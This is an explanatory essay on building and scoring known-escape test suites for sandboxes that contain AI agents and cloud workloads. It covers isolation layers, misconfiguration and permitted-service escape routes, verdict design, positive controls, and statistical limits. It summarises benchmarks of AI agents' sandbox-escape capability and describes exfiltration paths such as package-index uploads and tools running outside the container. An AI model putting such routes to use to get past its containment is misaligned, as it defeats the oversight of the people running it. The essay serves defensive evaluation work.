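# Testing Sandboxes with Suites of Known Escapes: What the Results Can and Cannot Establish

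## Sandboxes, escapes and the question a known-escape suite asks

A sandbox is a computing environment that should keep the code running in it from affecting anything outside. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run many customers' programs on one machine. Researchers who evaluate AI agents (language models that act through tools, often by running shell commands) use them to contain what the agents do. An escape is any action by which code in the sandbox reads, changes or reaches something the sandbox should have kept it from. Security researchers have published many escapes. A known-escape suite is an automated, repeatable set of tests that attempts these escapes and reports which ones the sandbox blocks.

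Suppose a team is about to give an AI agent a shell in such an environment. The team first runs the suite, and every test comes back blocked. The team can conclude that none of the listed attempts worked on that machine, with those settings, on that day. But it presumably wants to conclude that the agent will stay inside, which is a much larger claim. That claim requires further premises about how the sandbox works, what kinds of escape exist, and whether the list resembles what an agent would try. Incidents during AI evaluations in 2026 have given some urgency to checking those premises.

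### What the code inside still shares with the host

The host is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. One or more isolation layers separate the code from the host, and each layer is a single mechanism that enforces the boundary. The layers differ mostly in what they let the code and the host share, and an attacker has to work with what is shared.

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from other processes, although they all use the same kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs ask it for files, memory and network access through system calls. Linux has several tools for isolating processes, which Wong, Chekole and colleagues survey in *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021). Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of a resource, such as the list of running processes. Control groups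 limit how much processor time and memory the group can use. Capabilities divide the administrator account's powers into units that the container software can remove one by one, and system-call filters block some requests to the kernel. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, explains capabilities as what a process can do and namespaces as where it can do it. For example, a process with the power to kill any other process can kill only those in its own process namespace.

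All of these tools are part of the same kernel that the contained code still calls. The developers of gVisor, an alternative that Google started, describe such code as one system call away from compromising the host. Filters shrink the part of the kernel that the code can reach, but any flaw in the remaining part is a flaw in the host. Shrinking it further means tailoring the filter to each program, and a filter loose enough for every program leaves most of the kernel exposed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises treating a hypervisor as the bare minimum and putting the container inside it, as cited in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

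gVisor itself is a user-space kernel. It places a second kernel, written from scratch in the memory-safe language Go, between the program and the host, and runs it as an ordinary program called the Sentry. When a process in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in a table it keeps and answers, and no request reaches the host. Other requests do need the host's help, and for those the Sentry makes system calls of its own from a short permitted list. The code inside therefore shares the host's kernel at one remove, along with the processor and any files or connections that the operator has mapped in. A full breakout, the developers argue, takes one exploit against the Sentry and another against Linux, which have no code in common.

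Van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, found that "secure containers" such as gVisor cause more system calls on the host than plain containers do, which gives them a larger attack surface by the paper's metric. They concluded that any security advantage must come from layered defenses. The finding is a useful check on marketing claims, but the metric probably overstates the exposure. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a program in the sandbox cannot choose the arguments of the system calls that the Sentry makes, and kernel exploits often rely on crafted arguments.

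A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which a hypervisor separates from the host. Code that takes over that kernel completely is still inside the VM. The VM and the host share the hypervisor, the processor, and the simulated disks and network cards that host software operates for the VM. Brooker (2020), introducing a paper on Amazon's Firecracker, describes the traditional choice as one between VMs, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. Firecracker is a microVM system, meaning it cuts the simulated computer down to essentials. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer count 7 devices in Firecracker and more than 40 in the general-purpose emulator QEMU. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the short device list reduces the attack surface and speeds up startup.

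Even so, a VM isolates a program less completely than people tend to assume. gVisor's developers, who have an interest in promoting a rival design, point out that device code in the host's kernel can be more complex than a system call, and that a bug there is just as dangerous. Programs also leave traces of their activity in shared hardware, and a program in another VM on the same processor can sometimes read these traces through a side channel. Some sharing is deliberate. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a microVM with its own kernel, but University of Cambridge guidance on that product lists the project's working files among the things available inside, because the agent needs them to do its work.

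Network controls are a different sort of layer. They limit egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, but don't restrict access to the kernel. According to *Sandbox Network Isolation* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, a sandbox on METR's Hawk platform has no internet access until someone lists the hosts it may contact. The code then shares those hosts with the outside world.

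A task may also run without the isolation layer the team chose. METR's *Isolation Levels* offers gVisor and two kinds of microVM, but none of them can give the code inside access to a graphics processor (GPU). A task that needs a GPU can run at the strict level only if the operator grants an exception, and its container then runs directly on the host's kernel. A pass under gVisor would be no evidence that this container blocks the same escapes.

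### Four classes of escape

Escapes fall into four classes, according to what the attacker relies on.

- A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves the boundary open although the software works as designed. An operator who exposes the container engine's control interface inside a container has in effect handed over the host.
- A disclosed flaw left unpatched is a bug with a public record, usually under a CVE number (the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability), whose fix this particular host lacks.
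- A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone uses it.
- A route through a permitted service uses a connection or tool that the operator opened on purpose.

Each class has its own remedy. Marchand and colleagues prescribe tight configuration for misconfigurations and timely patching for disclosed flaws. Neither helps against a zero-day, where the defender depends on whatever layer stands behind the broken one. A permitted service is more awkward to deal with, because the defender has to narrow it without breaking the work that needs it.

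Misconfigurations are easy to overlook because vulnerability databases mostly omit them. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* gives the exposed control interface as an example. Code can use it to escape the sandbox and start unsandboxed containers on the host, but the project assigns no CVE because secure deployments do not expose the interface and an ordinary container would be vulnerable in the same way. That policy is reasonable for a software project, but a test suite drawn only from CVE records would omit one of the simplest escapes.

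Unpatched flaws also go unnoticed because a sandbox with old software starts up just as well as one with new software. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. Inspect's start-up checks confirm that the container software has the features the framework needs, but UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that they do not check for security updates.

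A zero-day becomes a disclosed flaw when someone reports it, even if the sandbox itself hasn't changed. A suite can therefore cover disclosed flaws only up to its last update, and it can include a zero-day only if the tester knows of one that hasn't been disclosed.

The line between a misconfiguration and a permitted service is blurrier. One workable test is whether closing the opening would hinder the task. No ordinary coding task needs control of the host's container engine, so exposing it is a mistake. Many tasks do need to download packages, but the access that allows this can also let data out. According to METR's network documentation, none of the controls on its microVM networks stops data sent to an allowed host, such as an upload to a package index. The exception is GitHub, where copying a repository works but uploading to one does not. METR's separate egress proxy mostly restricts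 allowed hosts to read-type requests, but the address of a read request can carry data out.

Tools create the same problem even when no network rule is involved. Docker tells users of its microVM product that some tool servers run on the host, outside the VM, and should be treated as trusted parts of the host. Some model providers run web search on their own machines, which the sandbox's network rules do not govern. *17,600 Actions*, a Docker blog post, lists a permitted service that becomes an escape path as a separate kind of failure. That seems correct, since it can happen even when every patch is in place and the configuration is exactly what the operator intended.

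### The suite as a regression test

The idea behind a known-escape suite comes from regression testing, a common practice in software engineering. When programmers fix a fault, they often keep a test that would trigger it and rerun that test after every later change, so that they notice if the fault returns. Each test supports only the claim that one particular fault is absent. The practice is useful because fixed faults do come back, for example when somebody restores an old file or rewrites a function without knowing why it contained an odd-looking line.

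Old faults can return in more ways in a sandbox than in most programs, because many of the fixes are in software that other people maintain. Kernel maintainers have usually fixed a published kernel escape, but a host has the fix only if someone installed a version that includes it. A machine rebuilt from last year's image will lack this year's fixes. Faults can also return through settings, when a privilege enabled for one task stays enabled for the next.

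METR's documentation gives an example of the practice. Hawk has a gate that rejects containers with dangerous settings. Before shipping an update that touches the gate, developers must add representative cases to its test suite and run the suite on a disposable cluster. These tests check that the gate refuses bad settings and do not attempt escapes, so they guard against misconfigurations returning but provide little evidence about the other three classes. The tests are also skipped if no cluster is specified, so a run without failures may mean that they never ran.

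### Boundary tests and capability tests

The same escape scenarios can be used to test either a sandbox or an agent. A boundary test runs a fixed attack, normally a script known to work on a vulnerable system, to find out whether the sandbox blocks it. A capability test places an agent in a sandbox with a planted weakness to find out whether the agent can find and exploit it. SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark that Marchand and colleagues built, is a capability test.

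Results from capability tests do not transfer to boundary tests, or vice versa. If an agent succeeds at a capability test, the team learns that a weakness of that kind would be dangerous with this agent, but not whether the team's own sandbox has such a weakness. A passed boundary test shows only that one prepared attack failed, not what the agent would try next.

A team can test the agent and the sandbox together by running an agent in the sandbox it plans to use. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a set of 15 challenges for the Inspect framework, supports this by letting users swap in their own container configuration. However, each result then depends on both the agent and the sandbox. According to the documentation, a score of "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never properly attempted it. The published results include an example of the second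 case, in which three models in turn failed to exploit a planted weakness because the container lacked files they needed to build the attack. The weakness was still present, so it would have been wrong to take those scores as evidence that the sandbox was secure.

Boundary tests can also make a sandbox look weaker than it is. Some sensitive kernel interfaces appear open to code running inside gVisor, but according to METR's documentation, these are imitations with no effect on the host. A test that only looks for open interfaces would mark gVisor as weaker than a plain container. METR advises judging by whether the code reached the host.

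### Tooling, host and network

Reaching the host is only one way for an agent to exceed its limits. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three axes of isolation. The tooling axis restricts which tools a model may use and whether it may execute code. The host axis covers whether the model can escape to the underlying machine or compromise it. The network axis controls what the model can exchange with external systems, including the internet.

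Most published escape tests address the host axis. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, all 18 public scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench concern layers of the container stack. SandboxBench is broader, with 8 escape challenges, 3 on getting data past network filters and 4 on finding planted credentials, but it has no category for tools that run outside the container. This gap matters because, as Inspect's documentation explains, switching off a container's network restricts only the processes inside it, so a custom tool that runs in the evaluation program may still reach the internet on the agent's behalf.

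An agent can also learn a lot without crossing any of these boundaries. UK AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an environment with no external network access apart from internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its situation. The agent identified the institute by name, partly from domain names in network settings and certificates, and inferred the full name of the person running it. None of that required a container escape, so the same environment could have passed every test in a suite of container escapes.

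## How a known-escape suite is built and scored

A team building a known-escape suite can use an existing method. Developers of hypervisors, operating systems and phones have maintained tests for old security flaws for years, and their documentation describes most parts of the method. Many of these flaws aren't escapes, but the tests work the same way.

### Suites already in use

Xen is an open-source hypervisor whose developers publish security flaws as numbered Xen Security Advisories (XSAs) and maintain a test suite. Each test is a tiny kernel that boots in a VM, runs, and prints its result on the console, according to Xen Project's *Xen Test Framework*. Xen Project's *Introduction to tests* reserves a category for tests that each check for a specific vulnerability, and Xen Project's *Test index* covers 60 advisories by number. One of them, XSA-212, let code break out of its VM, but many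 of the others only let a VM crash the host or read stray memory.

The equivalent for Linux is the Linux Test Project (LTP), which SUSE, Red Hat, IBM and other companies maintain. LTP's *CVE catalog* lists reproducers, small programs that each trigger a known bug, for 101 CVEs dated from 2011 to 2026. Palethorpe (2017), in *CVE Tests*, submitted an early batch with a library for triggering races, which are bugs that appear only when two operations coincide. The catalog pairs each CVE number with a test name but doesn't indicate which flaws would let code out of a container, so a team building an escape suite has to pick those out itself. LTP is mostly a check on patching, and its *Test case tutorial* recommends it for making sure that bug fixes have reached the older kernels that distributors still support.

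The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security AutoRepro* describes a similar tool for phones, a kit for writing tests of the flaws in Android's security bulletins. Outside researchers mainly use it to send Google reproducible attacks when they claim a reward.

Atomic Red Team comes from the security industry and has a different purpose. It is a library of small scripted attacks, each matched to an entry in ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques. The relevant entry is *Escape to Host* (2021), and *T1611*, named after the entry's identifier, lists two tests for it. Donohue writes in *Atomic Red Team adds tests for cloud and containers* that its makers designed the library to validate visibility and detection coverage. It helps defenders find out whether they would notice an attack, which is separate from whether the boundary would stop it.

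The second of the two escape tests works only in a container that already has excessive privileges, and the instructions tell a tester whose container lacks them to restart it in an insecure state. This is sensible if the goal is to set off an alarm, but a team that wants to know whether its sandbox holds would then be testing a different configuration from the one it uses.

### One test from start to finish

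In a hypothetical example, a published flaw in a container runtime let code in a container write files on the host, and a tester wants to know whether a particular sandbox still allows this.

The tester first has to decide whether the flaw can be tested. In December 2024 a user asked for a test for a new Xen Security Advisory (XSA) about speculative attacks, which exploit a processor's guesses about what a program will do next. Cooper (2024) replied in the mailing-list thread *XEN* that there was none and that "not all XSAs are amenable to testing in this way". The invented flaw is easier to test because its outcome is visible. The tester only has to replace whatever an attacker would do on the host with something harmless, such as writing a short file.

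The next step is to identify the preconditions, which a system must meet for the attack to make sense on it. These can be narrow. For example, the flaw behind Xen Project's *XSA-444* matters only for one type of VM, on certain versions of Xen and on AMD processors. Linux Test Project's *Ground Rules* require tests to check for kernel features on the running system, since what a kernel supports depends on its configuration as well as its version. Version numbers are also unreliable because distributors copy features and fixes into older kernels.

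A test's preconditions should not include the weakness it tests for. If they do, the test will not run on any sound sandbox, and the tester will have run a configuration check without realizing it. The second atomic test has this problem.

The Android Open Source Project recommends a pattern for attempting an escape that other suites could copy. The test first tries the forbidden action by ordinary means and confirms that the system blocks it. It then triggers the flaw and tries the same action again. If the action succeeds this time, the attack allowed it. Without the first try, a file that was already open to everyone would look like a successful exploit. The guidance also reserves a fixed message for proven attacks, so a test that breaks for another reason fails without that message.

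Proof of an escape should come from outside the boundary, because the code inside can be wrong about what it has reached. In gVisor, for example, it may mistake an imitation kernel interface for the host's. The tester looks for the planted file on the host, or for a network request on a server they control. A fresh random token in the file or request rules out a leftover from an earlier run. The tester also has to wait long enough, because one of the atomic tests can take up to a minute to deliver its message from the host. A script that stopped checking after thirty seconds could record a block even though the escape had worked.

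Some flaws don't allow this kind of proof. Xen Project's *XSA-203* describes a test that provokes a fault in the hypervisor to see whether Xen "falls over". A crash is good evidence that the flaw is present, but it doesn't show that code could have escaped.

The tester then cleans up. The Linux Test Project requires every test to leave the system as it found it, even when the test ends early. Clean-up is easy to get wrong. In *T1611*, the first test's clean-up step names a different container from the one the attack starts. Velociraptor, a security tool that can run atomic tests, relays a warning that they may leave a system in an undesirable state. Destroying the machine after each test is safer, if the team has the resources.

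Finally, the tester records the versions of the kernel, runtime, hypervisor and suite, along with the processor model and settings, because the result applies only to that combination. The Linux Test Project advises people who change a kernel's code or options to test their own build in the environment where it will run. It estimates that testing in a VM gives about 90% of the coverage of testing on a physical machine, and vice versa.

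### The outer sandbox

An escape test might succeed, so its host should be expendable. The whole setup therefore usually runs inside a second sandbox. A disposable VM serves as the host, the attack tries to cross from the container into that VM, and the planted file appears there if the attack succeeds. SandboxEscapeBench, the agent benchmark, nests its targets in the same way.

Crashes are probably the more common reason for this precaution. The Linux Test Project warns against running its tests on production systems. Moese (2018) cautioned in *Add regression test for CVE-2017-17053* that a kernel with that flaw "will die in most cases" when the test runs. The user in the Xen thread had tried the test suite on his own machine, which rebooted under one kernel and shut down under two others. Cooper suggested starting again with the simplest test, which only prints a greeting, and expected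 even this to bring the machine down, which would mean the crash had nothing to do with any particular advisory.

The outer sandbox can also distort results. It may hide a processor feature that the attack needs, and testing a hypervisor inside a VM requires running one hypervisor on top of another. Sometimes the test system must deliberately differ from the real one. Some Xen tests need a debugging option that opens part of the hypervisor to arbitrary testing, and the Xen Project says nobody should enable it in production. A pass with the option on supports a claim about the production system only if the relevant code behaves the same with the option off, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

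### Five verdicts

A suite needs at least five verdicts to keep different outcomes apart.

- Escaped: the proof appeared outside the boundary.
- Blocked by the intended control: the patch, setting or layer that should stop this attack did stop it.
- Blocked by something else: the attack failed for another reason, and the weakness may still be there.
- Not applicable: the sandbox lacks the component that the attack targets.
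- Inconclusive: the test crashed, timed out or ended without evidence either way.

Existing suites use a similar set of verdicts. The table lists the verdicts here next to the closest results in Xen Project's documentation and in *LTP Output/Log*, a key to LTP's result codes.

| Verdict | Xen result | LTP result |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped | Failure | TFAIL |
| Blocked by the intended control | Success | TPASS |
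| Blocked by something else | no separate result | no separate result |
| Not applicable | Skip | TCONF |
| Inconclusive | Error | TBROK |

The missing row matters especially for sandboxes. The Linux Test Project (LTP) is mainly used to test a kernel directly, with few layers between the test and the flaw. Inside a sandbox, a system-call filter may reject a request before the attack reaches the flawed code. According to LTP, its library reports TCONF when the kernel doesn't implement a system call. A filter that returns "not implemented" would presumably also produce TCONF, and a reader would conclude that the flaw was irrelevant when a single filter rule was blocking access to it.

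Merging verdicts causes trouble in practice. Linaro (2025), an engineering organisation that tests Linux kernels, published a log that lists a CVE test under "Failure", with a hint that the kernel might be vulnerable. The summary below it counts no failures and one broken test, because a device the test needed was missing. Another test in the log was counted as failed because it got error 38 instead of either of the two expected errors. On Linux, error 38 means that the kernel doesn't implement the function, so "not applicable" would have been a better verdict.

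Four months later, the test that Moese added produced a more misleading result. Kamboju (2018), in *LTP CVE cve-2017-17053 test failed on x86_64 device*, reported that it failed on the newest kernels and passed on four older ones, as it would if an old flaw had returned. But the summary showed no passes and no failures, because the test had stopped when it found the kernel already "tainted", meaning that an earlier fault had set a flag that Linux keeps until the machine restarts. Lin, in *Move CVE test out of ubuntu_ltp*, described the same problem at Ubuntu, where an unrelated test could set the flag and make later CVE tests fail. Lin's remedy was to run the CVE tests separately, which required one extra deployment.

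These were all false alarms, so someone investigated them. Counting an inconclusive test as a pass is worse because a pass gives no one a reason to check.

### Positive controls and false passes

A false pass is a test that reports a block even though an attacker could still exploit the same weakness. Missing files, which stopped the three models in SandboxBench, can also make a scripted attack fail, and so can a typo in the script. In either case the planted file never appears, just as if the boundary had held.

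A positive control reveals a broken test. The tester runs the same test on a deliberately vulnerable system, where the escape should succeed. If the test reports a block there too, it is broken, and its passes elsewhere are not evidence that a sandbox works.

LTP's reviewers ask for such controls. In *Add test for CVE 2021-38198*, Palethorpe (2022) reviewed a test for a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and asked its author, Martin Doucha, "Did you reproduce the bug?" Doucha had, on two older kernels that still contained it. But both kernels lacked a setting that the test prefers to use, so the test had taken its fallback route both times and nobody had tried the main one. Palethorpe decided that this wasn't important enough to check. That may well have been reasonable, but the control is evidence only for the fallback route.

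Controls are even more useful when an attack depends on a race. The Linux Test Project says it is quite common for a failure to show up in only 10% or even 1% of runs. An attack that depends on timing can therefore fail by chance on a vulnerable machine, and the test will report it as blocked. Repeating the control shows how often the attack succeeds on a vulnerable machine, and so how much evidence a single blocked attempt provides.

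A good control also changes one thing at a time. Suppose the attack succeeds on an old kernel without a system-call filter and fails on a new kernel with one. The tester can't tell whether the new kernel's patch or the filter stopped it. Running the attack on the old kernel with the filter, and on the new kernel without the filter, would show whether each defense stops it on its own. Changing one thing at a time is also the most reliable way to tell whether the intended defense stopped an attack or something else did.

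### Configuration checks and attack tests

A test can also read the sandbox's settings instead of attempting an escape. The small open-source project claude-sandbox, which runs Anthropic's Claude as a coding agent inside a Linux sandboxing tool called bubblewrap, uses both kinds of test. Its *Verification checks* page lists 18 fixed checks, most of which read settings. For example, they confirm that the process has no special capabilities, that a login token from the host is absent, and that certain directories are empty. *Locked-down defences* pairs each defence with the number of the check that covers it, and says that each defence closes a route by which data had been seen to leak. If a check fails, the command stops and names the defence that has regressed.

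Checks like these are quick and safe enough to run on a machine in service. They can also find dangerous settings that nobody has written an attack for. But a setting shows only how the system is supposed to behave. For example, the first of the 18 checks looks for an environment variable that marks the sandbox as active, but something could set that variable without the sandbox being active.

It isn't always obvious which setting a check should read. Linux keeps several capability lists for each process. The project reads the list of capabilities currently in effect, which is empty, as it should be. The list that sets the upper limit appears full when the project's network restrictions are on, but only because of how the layers nest, so a check that read that list would raise a false alarm.

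Other developers draw the same distinction. Apache Magpie has a tool that inspects the configuration files of coding agents, and its documentation says that live enforcement must be verified at run time. OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* warns that a sandbox can fail silently because of kernel bugs, misconfiguration or race conditions, so its agent attempts several forbidden operations after the sandbox starts. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)*, by contrast, relies on Anthropic's guarantee for sandboxes in Anthropic's cloud. For sandboxes that customers host themselves, it raises an error, which is right because the check cannot verify their isolation from outside and would have no evidence for a pass.

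When all 18 checks pass, claude-sandbox has the agent make up 10 new ways of breaking out and try them. These probes can find gaps that the fixed checks don't cover, but they differ from run to run, so the results of two runs aren't comparable and the probes don't amount to a known-escape suite. Each probe ends as blocked, escaped or inconclusive. Inconclusive probes don't change the command's exit code, so an automated pipeline that reads only the exit code would treat ten inconclusive probes the same as ten blocked ones.

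gilesknap (2026), in *Sandbox Breakout Probe Report*, the project's author, scaled this up to 200 probes by 20 agents. The agents first marked 24 as inconclusive, and after repeat runs the report gave all 200 as blocked. In another run, with the agents set to reason harder, gilesknap reported that they first marked two probes as escaped. An independent checker ran both again, and the final count was once more 200 blocked. The corrections may be right, as agents do misread their own results. But a verdict that moves from "escaped" to "blocked" on a second reading is uncomfortable, and a token planted on the host would have left less to interpret.

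### Six tests on two configurations

An invented example shows how much the scoring matters. A team runs a suite of six tests on two candidate sandboxes. One is an ordinary container with a system-call filter, on a host whose kernel is behind on updates. The other is a microVM that runs the task directly, with no container software on the machine. The team's script counts a test as passed if no token appears outside the sandbox, and it prints "6 of 6 passed" for both.

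| Test | Container | MicroVM | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the container engine's control interface | Blocked by the intended control | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| 2. Write to the host's disk through excess container privileges | Blocked by the intended control | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| 3. Exploit a published flaw in the container runtime | Blocked by the intended control | Not applicable | Never run |
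| 4. Exploit a published kernel flaw | Blocked by something else | Blocked by the intended control | Succeeded |
| 5. Exploit a published flaw in a graphics driver | Not applicable | Not applicable | Never run |
| 6. Send a request to a forbidden server | Blocked by the intended control | Inconclusive | Succeeded |

The container has no graphics processor, so test 5 doesn't apply and the score becomes 5 of 5. The team judged test 3 by the runtime's version number, which indicates that the fix is included, but nobody has ever seen that test succeed. Excluding it leaves 4 of 4. In test 4, the filter stopped the attack, but the kernel still had the flaw, so the escape may work if someone later loosens the filter for a task that needs it. Only three of the original six results show an intended control stopping an escape that the test is known to be able to carry out.

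More of the microVM's results have to be excluded. Tests 1, 2 and 3 target container software and test 5 targets a driver, none of which the microVM has. Test 6 timed out, but the team later found that its own receiving server had been down, so the timeout isn't evidence that the microVM blocked the attack. That leaves only test 4, which changes the score from "6 of 6" to 1 of 1. In that test, the attack took over the kernel inside the VM, but the hypervisor contained it.

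The microVM is probably the stronger boundary, but the suite barely tests it because the tests target containers and none of them attacks the hypervisor or the simulated devices. The counts of four for the container and one for the microVM therefore can't be compared as scores. The team needs tests for the hypervisor and simulated devices before it can compare the two, and it should rerun test 6 with the server switched on.

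### Keeping the suite current

A suite gets worse without maintenance, because attack scripts often depend on details that developers change for unrelated reasons, such as a memory layout or a default setting. After such a change, a script may fail on a kernel that still has the flaw. A positive control on an old kernel won't reveal the problem, because the script still works there. A better control is the current kernel with the fix removed. Doucha mentioned this in the exchange with Palethorpe as the way to settle a question that tests on the older kernels couldn't settle.

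The Xen framework's history includes a lapse of this kind. The framework grew out of a test that a developer wrote while investigating XSA-106, a flaw in how Xen imitates processor instructions. More urgent work repeatedly delayed tidying up the test for general use. About a year later, the release for XSA-156 introduced a fault that could trap VMs in endless loops. The Xen Project says the old test would have caught this fault if it had been usable. The tests run quickly, and the framework's announcement, *Xen Test Framework* (2016), put the longest at a tenth of a second.

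Turning new advisories into tests takes more effort, and suites fall behind. The Xen index has no tests for advisories between XSA-339, from September 2020, and XSA-444, from October 2023, although the Xen Project lists about 100 in that range. The index ends at XSA-472, from September 2025, and 36 more advisories had followed by the end of July 2026. Part of the gap is understandable because many of these advisories concern hardware leaks, Linux drivers or management software that a tiny test kernel can't easily exercise. A team that runs the whole suite should still check which years it covers.

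AI tools might speed up writing tests, but the Linux Test Project tells contributors to treat AI output as untrusted and to verify it against actual behavior on a reproducer. For an escape test, that means confirming that the escape succeeds on a vulnerable system before counting the test's passes.

Writing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone runs it. Wang (2023), in *runtest/cve*, accepted a patch that added several existing tests missing from LTP's list of CVE tests to run. Tests are also removed from suites, as when Mashnitskaya (2025), in *Revert "STS test for Android Security CVE-2021-0339"*, removed an Android test because it was no longer valid. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Kernel Selftests* says that new tests should be able to run on older kernels and skip cleanly where they don't apply, so that one current suite can serve many versions. Because tests are added, removed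 and skipped, two scores of "40 of 40" a year apart may cover different tests, and a team can compare them only if it kept the verdict for each test.

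## What logic and statistics allow a passed suite to show

Good scoring and regular maintenance make each verdict more trustworthy, but a passed suite still can't rule out escapes that nobody has tried. One planted token found on the host is enough to show that the boundary is open, whereas finding none shows only that the boundary held against that attack. Even after a hundred more blocked attacks, an untried one may succeed. A team with a passed suite therefore has to work out how far the result applies beyond the listed attacks, and some common ways of calculating this produce numbers that mean very little.

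### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Any feasible sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...".

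People tend to quote that conclusion without Dijkstra's remedy. He was objecting to tests that treat a mechanism as a black box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In *On the reliability of programs*, he argued that someone who studies the internal structure can reason that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". A sandbox tester can reason the same way. If a VM has no simulated network card, checking the device list is enough to rule out every attack on that card's code, published or not. But this conclusion comes from knowing the design, and the number of blocked attacks adds almost nothing to it.

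Reasoning from the design can also go wrong. Marcel Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that it keeps information separate, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, researchers showed that the Spectre attack could still leak secrets through the timing effects of a processor's speculative execution. The proof applied to a model of the machine that did not include timing.

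### Herley's thesis

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) draws a more general consequence from the asymmetry. It divides all systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that won't. Watching a system fail shows that it belongs in the bad group, but no observation can show that a system belongs in the good group, because the failure may not have happened yet. Herley used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the prediction that someone will guess it.

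Evidence can refute the claim that passing the suite is sufficient for containment, but not the claim that passing is necessary for security. A single escape from a sandbox that passed would refute "Every sandbox that passes this suite will contain the agent." Refuting "Every sandbox that doesn't pass is insecure" would require finding a secure sandbox that fails the suite, and nobody can observe that a sandbox is secure. New evidence can therefore give a reason to add a security measure, but never a reason to remove one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) uses this result to explain why organizations find it easier to add controls than to remove them. It describes Herley's set of secure systems as undecidable, which goes further than Herley does, since his argument is about what people can observe, not what a computer can decide.

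In known-escape suites, the thesis matters more for configuration checks than for attack tests. If an attack test leaves a token on the host, the tester has seen a bad outcome and needs no theory of what security requires. But failing a sandbox because a forbidden capability is switched on rests on the claim that a safe sandbox must have it switched off, and no amount of trouble-free running would refute that claim. So a suite made mostly of configuration checks will probably accumulate requirements that nobody can justify dropping.

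Weakening the claim, for example to "sandboxes that pass suffer fewer escapes", can still leave it hard to refute. Herley gives several reasons why finding no difference might not refute such a claim. The measure may be a backup, like a ship's lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route. The attack may also be rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years, which a team running a few dozen sandboxes cannot do.

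Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) give the best reply to this line of thought, on its philosophy of science, in *Practicing a Science of Security*, which answers a related paper, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They argue that falsification is an outdated standard, and that working scientists judge explanations of how things happen, using case studies and other structured observation as well as experiments. They also dispute that refuting evidence is always definitive. In security, what counts as a refutation depends on who has permission to do what, which is a policy decision.

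Both points apply to sandboxes. A team that knows why an attack failed has learned something about other attacks that need the same opening, which it couldn't learn from a count of passes alone. And an upload through a permitted package index is an escape only if the team meant to forbid it, so even a successful attack proves the boundary open only once somebody has defined the boundary. But neither point removes the asymmetry, because understanding why 18 attacks failed is little help with a nineteenth that works in a different way.

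### Eighteen blocked attacks and the rule of three

Statisticians have a standard method, the "rule of three", for data in which the feared event never occurs, and it is tempting to apply it to a passed suite. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a serious complication. After n such operations, the rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of a serious complication at about 3/n.

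The derivation is short. If every attempt has the same chance r of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all n fail is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent escape attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because at any higher rate, n straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the same formula for other confidence levels. The approximation 3/n is close enough when n is above about 30.

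If a sandbox blocks all 18 tests in a suite, the exact 95% upper limit is about 15%, and the 3/n shortcut gives 17%. But the suite doesn't support the cautious-sounding claim that, with 95% confidence, no more than about 15% of attacks would get through.

The formula assumes a random sample from some population of attacks. The attacks in a known-escape suite are mostly ones that maintainers have had time to fix, so they are more likely to fail than attacks that nobody has reported. This bias makes the sandbox look safer by an unknown amount. The attempts aren't independent either. If one system-call filter stops ten of the 18 attacks, those ten results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

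Even an accurate percentage of attacks blocked would not show how likely an attacker is to escape, because the attacker chooses which attacks to try. Suppose 1% of all possible attacks work. An attacker who picked attacks at random would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, while one who already knew an attack that works would need only one.

A team also cannot improve the limit by running the suite again. A hundred rounds of 18 deterministic tests produce 1,800 blocked attempts, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.17%, but if nothing on the machine has changed, the team learns nothing from the rounds after the first.

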